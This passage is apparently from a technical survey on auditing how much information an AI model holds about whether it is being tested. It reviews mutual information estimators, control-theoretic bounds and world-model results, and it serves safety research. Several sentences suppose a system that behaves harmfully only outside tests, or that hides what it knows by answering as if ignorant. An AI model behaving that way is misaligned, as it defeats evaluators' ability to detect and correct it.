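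The table shows average errors in nats with 10,000 samples. In the second column, one variable is a rounded version of the other and takes only a few values, so this column is the closest to an audit with a discrete *S*. In the third column, a trained invertible network bends the data into an S-shaped surface.

| Estimator | Normal, truth 1 | Discrete, truth 1 | S-shaped, truth 1 | Normal, truth 10 |
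|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 3.79 |
| WKL | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 3.01 |
| MINE | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 3.88 |
| NWJ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 4.59 |
| InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 3.89 |
| MINDE-C | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.28 |
| MINDE-J | 0.61 | 1.85 | 0.10 | 1.94 |

MINDE-J is the worst method in the first column and the best in the third. WKL's error on the discrete data equals the true value at every level tested, so WKL seems to have returned zero each time. That rules it out for a yes-or-no *S*. The third column shows that a small true value does not make estimation easy. Bending the data raised InfoNCE's error from 2% to 56% of the true value.

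When the true value is 10 nats, every method is far off, even on normal data. Part of the reason may be that two normal variables share 10 nats only if their correlation is within about a billionth of 1. An error of one millionth in the correlation already makes values above roughly 6.6 nats hard to tell apart.

With few dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were generally more accurate than the variational ones at high values, and they needed far less computation. On one heavy-tailed distribution with a true value of 10 nats, WKL was off by 1.1 nats and KSG by 1.8, while the best variational estimator was off by 3.9. This ranking changes as dimensions are added. The next table shows average estimates from 100,000 samples when each dimension contributes 2 nats. The last column uses the same data as the one before it, with each coordinate transformed to be uniform.

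| Estimator | 1 dimension, truth 2 | 8 dimensions, truth 16 | 64 dimensions, truth 128 | 64 uniform dimensions, truth 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 2.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| WKL | 2.0 | 17.8 | 60.7 | 10.1 |
| MINE | 2.0 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| NWJ | 2.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| InfoNCE | 1.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| MINDE-C | 2.0 | 15.7 | 99.6 | 50.1 |
| MINDE-J | 2.0 | 15.7 | 103.1 | 30.9 |

KSG's estimate falls from 8.9 to 5.0 nats while the true value rises from 16 to 128, so an auditor using it to compare two systems could rank them in the wrong order. WKL's ten runs had a standard deviation of about 17 nats, so their average of 17.8 makes the method look more reliable than it is. Only MINDE's estimates rise with the true value, but they fall by half or more when the coordinates are made uniform, even though the dependence is unchanged. An auditor could undo this change by transforming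 each coordinate back to a normal distribution, but a map that mixes coordinates would be harder to undo.

MINDE can estimate a wide range of values, but it needs a lot of data. With four dimensions and a true value of 8 nats, MINDE-C gave 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. Over the same sample sizes, KSG rose from 3.4 to 6.6 and MINE stayed between 6.2 and 6.8. With too little data, a generative estimator would therefore raise a false alarm by greatly overestimating what the system knows, while the other two would underestimate it.

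Foresti and colleagues argue that no estimate from $N$ samples can exceed $\ln N$ nats without assumptions about the distribution. Such a limit holds for guaranteed lower bounds, but their own results suggest it is too strict for estimates. With 100 samples, where $\ln N$ is 4.6, WKL gave an estimate of 8.35 nats when the true value was 8.

They also report that variational estimators still work with as few as 500 samples if the true information is small. With one-dimensional variables, cutting the sample from 10,000 to 500 raised InfoNCE's average error from about 1.1 nats to between 1.5 and 1.8, depending on network size, and barely affected MINE's. These averages seem to include cases where the true information is high, which probably cause most of the error, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a single bit can be measured with 500 samples.

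Estimators also made large errors at moderate values when most samples were uninformative. In one test, both variables usually took the same fixed symbol and occasionally shared a detailed message. When the true value was 3 nats, all three variational estimators were off by about a third, compared with less than 3% on normal data. A system that recognises its situation only in rare interactions could cause similar errors.

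Foresti and colleagues paired 50,000 MNIST digits by class and gave the estimators the raw pixels. When the true value was 1 nat, MINE was off by 0.34 nats, NWJ by 0.74 and MINDE-C by 0.27, and the rest either ran out of time or broke down numerically. Raw CIFAR-10 photographs were harder, so the team first trained a network to condense each one into fewer numbers. With 16 numbers per photograph, KSG's error was at most 0.01 nats for every true value from 0 to 2.3 nats, and the variational estimators' errors were at most 0.03. With 512 numbers, the variational estimators' errors stayed below about 0.05 nats, while KSG ran out of time and both versions of MINDE failed.

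When the true mutual information was zero, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE gave 0.00 nats on the images. MINDE-C gave 0.06 or 0.07 nats where it ran. This error is about 0.1 bits, far more than the 0.005 bits in the earlier example of a system that does harm only outside tests.

The benchmark's results support its main conclusion that no class of methods is best in every case. For an audit of one bit, the results favour KSG or a variational estimator applied to a compact summary of the activations. But the summary worked so well on CIFAR-10 because it kept the class, which was the only thing the photographs shared, and an auditor does not know whether a summary keeps *S*.

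### When few dimensions carry the dependence

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, by Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, examines when neural estimators can handle hundreds of dimensions with few samples. In its main test, *X* and *Y* each start as 10 hidden normal variables. Each variable in *X* is correlated with one in *Y*, and the two sets share 4 bits of information. Two fixed random networks then expand *X* and *Y* to 500 dimensions each. The estimator is given only the 500-dimensional versions, and 256 samples were enough for an estimate of 4.1 ± 0.2 bits.

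The number of hidden dimensions turned out to matter much more than the number of observed ones. Spreading the same 4 bits over 100 hidden pairs reduces each pair's correlation from 0.65 to 0.23, and InfoNCE then recovered only part of the information even with tens of thousands of samples. With 500 hidden pairs, the correlation is 0.11 and the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. For a linear version of the problem, Abdelaleem and colleagues derived the number of samples at which the signal first stands out from chance correlations. It grows roughly as

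$$N \sim \frac{K_Z^2}{I},$$

where $K_Z$ is the number of hidden dimensions and *I* the total information. The square appears because extra dimensions both add chance correlations and leave less signal in each pair. Their full formula gives about 550 samples for 100 hidden dimensions and 18,000 for 500. These are thresholds for detecting any information at all, and an accurate estimate takes more.

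They turn this into a protocol that an auditor could follow with most neural estimators.

1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate approaches the cap set by the batch size, switch to SMILE with the regularised critic described below.
2. After each pass through the training data, evaluate the critic on a held-out batch. The held-out value rises at first and falls once the critic begins to memorise. Go back to the peak, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
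3. Use a separable critic, which condenses each variable into a short list of numbers, and lengthen the lists until the estimate stops rising.
4. Split the data into $\gamma$ equal parts, for each $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, and repeat the estimate on every part.
5. Plot the average estimate against $\gamma$, where $\gamma = 0$ represents unlimited data. To check that the points lie close to a straight line, fit a curve with a linear and a quadratic term. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest $\gamma$ and fit again.
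6. If this leaves nothing above $\gamma = 5$, report that the estimate is unreliable. Otherwise, extend a straight line to $\gamma = 0$ and report the value there with its prediction interval.

Step 2 reports the training value, although machine learning normally reports results on held-out data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value is too low on average, and in their tests the training value at the peak was closer to the truth. Their argument assumes that the critic is close to the best possible one. The training value is also not a lower bound, so an auditor who needs one would need to evaluate the chosen critic on a further batch not used for training or stopping.

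The regularised critic, VSIB, deals with overfitting at high values. An ordinary separable critic maps each sample to a point. VSIB maps it to a small cloud, a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and training penalises clouds that differ much from a standard normal distribution:

$$L = I^E(X;Z_X) + I^E(Y;Z_Y) - \beta\, I(Z_X;Z_Y).$$

$Z_X$ and $Z_Y$ are the condensed versions of *X* and *Y*, the first two terms are the penalties, and $\beta$ (here a weight, set to 512) keeps the emphasis on the information between $Z_X$ and $Z_Y$. Overlapping clouds make it hard for the critic to memorise the training samples by giving each one its own location. When the true value was 8 bits, plain SMILE overestimated it more and more as the sample grew, while SMILE with VSIB stayed close to 8 from about 100 samples upwards. When the true value was 4 bits, all versions did well, so VSIB probably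 adds little to an audit of a one-bit *S*.

The two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits on the same 500-dimensional data, with 16,384 samples, when the true value was 4 bits. The protocol also did well on noisy MNIST digits paired by class, where it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits and the true value was 3.32 bits.

The estimator's error bars and warnings deserve less trust than its estimates. In the main test, increasing the sample from 256 to 16,384 changed the estimate from 4.1 ± 0.2 to 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, which was less accurate despite the narrower interval. The interval measures scatter around the fitted line, so it doesn't reflect a bias that affects all the data equally.

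The protocol failed more clearly on the suite of Czyż and colleagues. For normal data with three dimensions per variable, twisted into a spiral, it gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats when the truth was 1.02. Abdelaleem and colleagues say that the check in step 5 flags such cases, but in their own results this one passed. A critic with layers of 256 units instead of 16 gave 0.99 ± 0.05. The remedy is to enlarge the whole critic, as well as the lists in step 3, until the estimate stops changing. Abdelaleem and colleagues did notice another estimator pass the check after giving 1.1 bits when the truth was 4, and they now recommend looking for points that fall systematically to one side of the line.

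### From test data to activations

An estimator's success on one collection of distributions is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Gritsai and colleagues trained a network called MIST to estimate information from synthetic data sets. With 300 to 500 samples, its mean squared error was 0.28 on families of distributions used in training and 8.8 on new families, although the same software had generated and transformed both. MIST is an extreme case because it learns directly from its test problems. But researchers also choose designs and settings for other estimators that do well on the standard suites, and no suite contains a language model's activations with a known amount of information about whether the model is being tested.

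The low-dimensional condition is also hard to verify. If *S* is the full state of an agent's environment, the dependence may involve hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows the number beforehand. Step 3 of the protocol gives an indication, since the estimate should level off when the lists are long enough, but it can also level off because there is too little data.

For a yes-or-no *S*, the low-dimension condition always holds in a sense, because the probability of a test given *R* is a single number that contains all the information in *R* about *S*. This is true even of the system with a secret list of states, which no estimator can detect. So low dimension is not enough, and the critic must also be able to learn how that number depends on thousands of activations. The frozen random networks in the main test are fairly smooth functions, which makes them easier to learn than some alternatives.

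A stable estimate can still be too low, because it shows only that the critic has extracted what it can from the features it receives. The CIFAR experiments in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* illustrate this risk. Using features from a frozen, pretrained image network, the estimates for CIFAR-100 settled at about 4 bits, although identifying the 100 classes perfectly would give 6.6. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman attribute the gap to similar-looking classes and treat 4 bits as an empirical upper limit. But the frozen network can only lose information, so the true amount in the images may be higher.

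An auditor can build a test with a known answer from the activations of the model under study, which is better than relying on other people's test data. The class-pairing method of Lee and Rhee is easy to adapt for this. Suppose the activations show without error whether a prompt is in English or French, and the auditor uses equal numbers of both. The auditor labels each prompt with its language, flips the label with probability $\beta$, and runs the estimator on the activations and the resulting labels. The correct answer is $1-H(\beta)$ bits, which is 0.531 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.005 for $\beta = 0.458$. The test uses real activations, and the auditor can use the same number of samples as in the actual audit.

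Language is probably an easy signal to detect, because it affects so many neurons. To test a fainter signal, the auditor labels each recorded state by tossing a coin, so that the real activations carry no information about the label. They then choose one direction in the activations and replace the state's component along it with a random number from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. If the two means lie one standard deviation above and below zero, the state carries 0.49 bits about the label. If they lie a tenth of a standard deviation above and below zero, it carries 0.007 bits. Rescaling the number to match the natural spread along that direction does not change these amounts.

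A harder test encodes the label in a combination of two directions. The auditor makes the values along both directions positive or negative at random, with matching signs for one label and opposite signs for the other. Neither direction alone then carries any information about the label, but the two together carry a full bit. An estimator that passes the easier test but misses this signal effectively detects only information carried by single directions.

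If the estimator misses a planted signal, a low estimate for the real *S* is very weak evidence that the activations carry little information about *S*. If it finds every planted signal, then the estimator can detect signals of those kinds and strengths in these activations with this many samples, but the model may still encode *S* in a way that nobody thought to plant.

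## What an agent's performance proves about its information

Success at a task can itself be evidence of information, so one approach needs no estimator. Someone who opens a lock with a million possible combinations on the first try almost certainly had the combination, about 20 bits of information, stored somewhere. The same reasoning applies to agents, which are systems that choose actions in an environment. An agent computes its actions from its parameters and internal state, so by the data processing inequality these must together hold at least as much information as the actions reveal.

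### Removing uncertainty from the environment

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much information a controller needs to make its surroundings more predictable. Let *X* be the state of the environment before the controller acts, *C* the action and *X′* the state afterwards. The controller removes $H(X)-H(X')$ bits of entropy, but this may take no information at all. A spring that closes a door leaves it shut wherever it stood before. The fair comparison is therefore with the best blind controller, which chooses its action without any information about *X*. If $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most entropy that a blind controller can remove, then

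$$H(X)-H(X') \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C).$$

Every bit that an agent removes beyond the blind maximum requires at least one bit of information about the state.

In the simplest example, the environment is a lamp that is on or off with equal probability, and the controller can only toggle it or leave it alone. Whether or not a blind controller toggles the lamp, it ends up on half the time, so the blind maximum is zero. A controller that always leaves the lamp off removes 1 bit of uncertainty and must have had 1 bit of information. If its light sensor is right 90% of the time, it can leave the lamp off in 90% of cases, which removes 0.531 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor provides. But if the controller also has a button that turns the lamp off whatever its state, it can remove the whole bit blindly, so a lamp that is always off doesn't show that the controller had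 any information.

The proof is short. As Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, point out, once the action is fixed, an informed controller behaves like a blind one that starts from a different distribution, namely the probabilities of *X* given *C*. Since learning *C* cannot increase the average uncertainty about *X′*,

$$H(X)-H(X') \le H(X)-H(X'|C) = I(X;C) + \big[H(X|C)-H(X'|C)\big].$$

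The term in brackets is an average of blind reductions from these other starting distributions, so it cannot exceed the blind maximum, as long as the maximum covers every possible starting distribution.

The most uncertainty a blind controller can remove must be calculated over all starting distributions, not only the actual one. Suppose a cart is equally likely to be in any of four positions. Action A moves the cart to position 1 if it is in position 2 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Action B moves it to position 1 from position 3 or 4, but also moves it from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A controller that knows only whether the cart is in the first two positions or the last two can always bring it to position 1, so it removes 2 bits of uncertainty about the position with 1 bit of information. A blind controller removes only 0.5 bits from the actual starting distribution, and an auditor who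 used that figure would wrongly conclude that the first controller had at least 1.5 bits of information. The correct blind maximum is 1 bit, which action A achieves when the cart is equally likely to start in position 1 or 2.

Touchette and Lloyd also apply the inequality to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. If every available action doubles the width of the range of possible states, uncertainty under a blind controller grows by at least 1 bit per step. To keep the range from growing, a controller must therefore obtain at least 1 bit about the state at every step.

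The inequality covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions an analogous result for repeated actions, though for a system's physical entropy. Few agents aim for low entropy, but *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions. Another problem for an audit is that the inequality concerns a state that the agent changes. An agent's actions don't change whether the present interaction is a test, so the inequality cannot measure evaluation awareness directly.

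### The information in an optimal policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) replaces entropy with a more common goal, maximising reward over time. The environment has *n* states and *m* actions. Each pair of state and action has a list of transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each state next. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy is a fixed table with one action for each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. Every state has a reward, and at least two of the rewards differ.

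An observer knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. When the observer learns which policy is optimal, they gain exactly

$$I = n\log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

about the environment. With 100 states and 4 actions this is 200 bits, or 2 bits for each state in which the agent has to pick one action out of four.

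The proof divides the space of possible environments into regions according to which policy is optimal, and all the regions have the same volume. For example, two policies might differ only in state 7, where one goes left and the other goes right. Swapping the effects of left and right in that state turns every environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is optimal. A second swap restores the original, so the swap matches the two regions one to one. It also leaves volumes unchanged, because it only exchanges some of the numbers that describe the environment. The two regions are therefore equally large, and the same holds for any two policies because a series of such swaps connects them.

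The regions also don't overlap, apart from boundaries with no volume. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing, for any two policies, an environment in which one earns more than the other. The optimal policy thus tells the observer which of $m^n$ equal regions contains the environment, which is worth $\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$ bits. The result holds whether the agent maximises its average reward, its total reward over a fixed number of steps, or a total that gives later rewards less weight. (If there is only one step, the agent must have some chance of starting in every state.)

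Without assumptions about the distribution, certifying 200 bits would take at least 10²⁹ samples. With the assumptions made here, the observer needs only the agent's action in each of the 100 states.

One of those assumptions is that the environment is random. A real agent works in a single environment, whose transition probabilities are fixed and so have no entropy. The 200 bits are defined only relative to a prior, with the actual environment treated as one draw from it. A single draw can differ greatly from the average, but here every policy is optimal in the same share of environments, so the observer always gains 200 bits. A table of randomly chosen actions would be optimal with probability only $4^{-100}$, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so we can safely conclude that something that depended on the environment, such as training or a designer, shaped the policy.

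The figure also depends heavily on the symmetry of the prior. Harwood and colleagues show that the prior doesn't have to be uniform, but swapping the effects of two actions in any one state must leave it unchanged. Most realistic environments break this symmetry. In a maze, for example, "left" means left in every cell, so its effect in one cell is good evidence of its effect in the next. If the prior lacks this symmetry, the information is at most $n\log_2 m$ bits and can be much lower. Suppose that in each of the 100 states, independently, the observer gives one action a 0.97 probability of being best and each of the other three a probability of 0.01. The optimal policy then provides only 24 bits. Under the uniform prior, even the policy "always go left" provides 200 bits if it is optimal, because the observer thought it so unlikely that left would be best everywhere.

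Exact optimality matters just as much. A policy that is wrong in a single state is not optimal, even if the mistake reduces the reward by only a billionth, and an agent trained on data will usually make some such mistakes. If two of the four actions in each state were good enough, learning that a policy was good enough would provide 100 bits instead of 200, and if three were good enough, about 42. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies to future work, along with agents that have memory, act randomly or see only part of the state.

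### Recovering the environment from many goals

A policy for one reward shows only which action is best in each state. An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, to within a known error. Richens and colleagues also argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is reputed to prove that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, shows only that a certain kind of controller acts deterministically, and that such a controller might take the same action in every state.

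The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *d* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

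Suppose the observer wants to know the probability *p* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The procedure is as follows.

1. Give the agent a goal that involves *t* trials. In each trial it must travel to *s* and take action *a*.
2. Let it choose between two ways to succeed. It can start with action *a* and then arrive in *s′* in at most *k* of the trials, or it can start with some other action *b* and then arrive in *s′* in more than *k* trials.
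3. Record its first action, which shows which option it chose.
4. Repeat this for increasing values of *k* until the agent switches to "at most *k*". Divide that *k* by *t* to estimate *p*.

The agent can always get back to *s* and cannot influence where action *a* leads, so its chance of success depends only on *p*. Choosing an option is a bet on how many times an event with probability *p* will happen in *t* trials. If *p* is 0.3 and there are 10 trials, the chance of at most two arrivals is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal agent switches at *k* = 3, so the estimate is 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

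A goal with *t* trials has depth $2t+1$, and in terms of depth the error satisfies

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 with 50 trials and 0.0075 with 5,000. The error shrinks faster for nearly optimal agents, roughly in proportion to $1/d$. These limits are least useful for rare transitions, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times larger than *p*.

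Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent reveals no such limits if it is optimal only for goals about the very next state. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any value of *p*. This is compatible with the result of Harwood and colleagues, which gives $n\log_2 m$ bits even for an agent that looks one step ahead, because their result is about the average number of bits. Environments in which all actions have the same effects have zero volume under a uniform prior, so they don't affect that average, but they do prevent any guarantee about an individual probability.

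Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. With 10,000 steps of training, the average error was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.031 for depth 200, after which deeper goals hardly helped. With 500 steps, it stayed at about 0.155. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it, so the test shows that the procedure can recover a model when the agent has one. The error that remains at great depth probably comes from the agents' own models. The test didn't cover agents that learn without an explicit model, for which the theorem is more interesting.

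### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. If the agent chooses randomly, the observer has to repeat each question to find the *k* at which "at most *k*" becomes the more probable choice. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success. The guarantee is also weaker. With *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 trials, the limit on the error rises from 0.075 to 0.12.

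The result also holds for agents that see only part of the state, or even nothing useful at all. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete any number of trials. It needs information about *p* only for its first choice. Cifuentes points out that this depends on defining the goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer to observations, and all states look the same, an agent can be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities. A deployed agent usually has only its observations, so this is a serious restriction for audits.

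A third result greatly simplifies the goals. The original procedure allows every order of arrivals and misses, about 10¹⁵ sequences for 50 trials. Cifuentes uses only two sequences at a time, a run of *r* arrivals and a run of *q* misses. An optimal agent chooses the first if $p^r$ is greater than $(1-p)^q$, and varying the two lengths narrows down *p*. The error shrinks in proportion to $\log d/d$, even for deterministic agents with a failure rate of up to one half, because the probabilities of long runs differ so much that an imperfect agent can rarely choose the wrong one.

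### When the agent is not competent everywhere

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. They prove that, for any fixed failure rate below 1, a deterministic, memoryless policy that is not optimal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if small disadvantages multiply, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of success at each step has only 37% of it after 100 steps. Richens and colleagues had argued that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. That remains true for any given depth, but a suboptimal agent of this kind cannot stay within the same failure rate as its goals get longer.

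Their second objection is that a policy alone may not determine individual transitions. Suppose an agent does badly on a set of goals, and an observer wrongly assumes that it does well. Lu and colleagues show that the same policy would do well in some false model of the environment, which differs from the true one in at least one transition probability. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who assume that the agent really is competent, but it shows that an observer who doesn't check this could infer a false model. The theorem guarantees only a small difference, though. Suppose the best possible chance of success is 0.9 and the depth is 100. If the agent has less than half of that chance and the observer assumes it has at least 90% of it, some transition probability is off by more than 0.0019. The actual error could be much larger.

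Their solution is to certify transitions one at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on only one transition probability. For a certified transition,

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left[\frac{1}{2(d+1)} + \delta\,p(1-p)\right].$$

With *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 100, this limits the error to 0.037, half the limit from Richens and colleagues. But the second term doesn't shrink with depth, so the older bound is better beyond a depth of roughly 500. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the objects it needed were at uncertified ones. Certification requires the true value of *p*, or a good estimate, as a reference.

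### Use in an audit

An auditor who built the environment, or runs it in a simulator, already has the true probabilities. To find out whether the agent's policy contains them, the auditor can run the querying procedure and compare the results with those probabilities. This doesn't require assuming that the agent is competent.

The number of bits can be very large. Suppose an environment has 1,000 independent transition probabilities, each equally likely beforehand to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A method that always determines each probability to within 0.01 provides at least $\log_2(1/0.02) \approx 5.6$ bits about each one, or at least 5,600 bits in total, far more than samples alone could certify. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, goals with 2,800 trials are enough to guarantee this accuracy.

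This procedure works for board games, mazes and simulated machines, where someone can list the states and calculate the best possible performance. Nobody can do that for a language model that answers questions or browses the web. Such a model may also be unable to follow goals that consist of thousands of either-or trials, in which case the procedure would measure how well the model understands the instructions.

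An auditor can apply the same idea to a yes-or-no situation variable *S*, without a model of the environment, by making success depend on *S*. How often the system names the setting correctly gives a lower bound on its information about *S*, as the 90/10 flag did.

None of these results gives an upper bound on what the agent knows. Even an agent with a complete map of its surroundings gets a lower bound of zero if it never acts on the map. Harwood and colleagues' figure is exact for the policy, but the agent may hold far more information than can be inferred from its policy for a single reward. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate an agent that has a good model but plans badly, and that probes of its activations might succeed where the procedure fails. A system that hides what it knows would be harder to measure, since it could choose its answers to look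 ignorant.

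## Experiments in which the true information is known

An agent may know much more than its performance shows, so researchers have also measured the information in agents' memories directly. These measurements are easiest to trust when the experimenters built the environment or generated the training data, because they can calculate how much information there was to store.

### Agents in mazes and on a mountain

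In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst trained small agents to find a treasure in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end. After that, it sees only that it is in the corridor until it reaches the junction, so it has to remember the sign for 50 steps, or 100 in a longer maze. It gains 4 points for reaching the treasure and loses 0.1 for a wrong turn or a bump into a wall.

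Each agent is a recurrent network, which updates its memory after every observation. It learns to predict the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Lambrechts and colleagues compared five designs of memory cell and trained each four times. At intervals during training, they collected 10,000 pairs of the agent's memory and the belief state, and used MINE to estimate the mutual information between the two. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the states of the maze, given everything the agent has observed.

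If the agent always moves where it intends to, an ideal observer knows its position and the sign exactly. The shorter corridor has 51 cells and there are two possible signs, so there are 102 states. An optimal agent visits them equally often, so the belief state has an entropy of $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits, which is the most information the agent's memory can hold about it. The estimates for the best agents reached about 6.5 bits. In the longer maze the maximum is 7.66 bits, and the estimates reached about 7.0.

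The ceiling makes these estimates more credible than MINE estimates usually are. MINE can err in either direction, and Lambrechts and colleagues computed the final value on the same samples that trained the critic, which tends to inflate it. An estimate of 9 bits would have been above the ceiling and exposed the error. The paper does not make a stronger argument for the estimates. The maze and the trained agent are both deterministic, so an optimal agent has only 102 possible histories, one for each state. If each history leaves even a slightly different memory, the true information is exactly 6.67 bits. In that case, the estimates are about 0.2 bits too low in the short maze and 0.7 bits too low in the long one, as expected from a good but imperfect critic.

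For the same reason, low estimates are harder to interpret. An agent may have lost its memory of the sign, or the memory may have become too faint for the critic to detect, and MINE gives a low estimate in both cases.

### Information and reward

Agents with more information in their memory generally earned more reward. In both deterministic mazes, no agent estimated to have less than 5 bits reached the maximum reward. The table shows the correlation between estimated information and reward across all cell designs and stages of training. In the third row, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In the last two, it climbs a simulated mountain and sees only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the final row, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

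| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze, 50 steps, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Both quantities rise during training, so some correlation would appear even if neither affected the other. The agent's behaviour also determines how much there is to know. If an agent keeps bumping into the wall behind it, it never leaves the first cell, and its memory has only the 1 bit on the sign to resolve. Part of the rise in the estimates may therefore come from agents visiting more of the maze. Lambrechts and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the measurement for one recurrent network design, the GRU, on histories with random actions mixed in, up to completely random behaviour, which covers the maze in the same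 way throughout training. The information still rose during training, though it was lower when more of the actions were random.

The task requires less information than the 5-bit threshold. To act optimally, the agent needs only the sign and its current observation, which together provide about 1.3 bits about the state. An agent that knew its exact position but had forgotten the sign would hold 5.7 bits and still take the wrong turn half of the time. The successful agents probably held more than they needed because they learned by predicting future reward, which requires knowing the distance to the treasure, since each step closer raises the discounted reward by 2%.

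Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, define the information a task requires by sorting all possible histories into groups. Two histories belong to the same group if they call for the same responses from then on, whatever happens next. The requirement in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. In one of their examples, a software agent has explored a program in one of six ways, and all that remains is to name the file to edit and the type of value it should return. The six histories lead to four different answers, so the agent needs 2 bits. Halfway down the maze corridor there are two groups, one for each sign, so the requirement is 1 bit.

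They also tested whether missing information causes failures, which correlations cannot show. They had language models store values and recall them later, and limited how many earlier results each model could see. When a required value was out of view, the models answered correctly 11.3% of the time. Putting the value back raised this to 100%, while inserting an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered it to 0%. The requirement is the minimum information needed for perfect performance, and an agent may hold far more.

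### Beliefs and irrelevant facts

When the agent can't be sure of its state, information about the belief state is different from information about the state itself. Suppose an ideal observer's probability that the treasure is up is always either 0.501 or 0.499, equally often. A memory that records which of the two it is holds a full bit about the belief state but only about 0.000003 bits about the treasure. In general, a memory can't hold more information about the state than about the belief state, because the belief state contains everything the agent's history reveals about the state. An auditor who wants to know how well a system can tell tests from real use should therefore measure information about *S* rather than about an ideal observer's probability for *S*.

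On the mountain, positions are continuous and the belief state has no simple formula. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a set of simulated positions, called particles, and gave these to the critic. The maximum number of bits is unknown here, and the estimate depends on the number of particles, because more particles describe the belief state more precisely, so these estimates are better suited to comparing agents than to counting bits.

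Another experiment included one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy observations of them. During training, the information in the agent's memory about these variables generally fell, while information about the maze rose. Both continued to change long after the agent had learned the optimal policy. With four irrelevant variables, the GRU agent's memory still held more information about them than about the maze, because those variables had much more entropy. In agents with another design, the BRC, information about the irrelevant variables did not fall even when there was only one.

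If tests and real use reward the same behaviour, the difference between them also does not affect the reward. The experiment suggests that training would then tend to reduce what an agent's memory holds about *S*, but slowly and perhaps not by much, so a developer could not assume that an agent does not know something just because the agent has no use for it.

### Hidden variables in text

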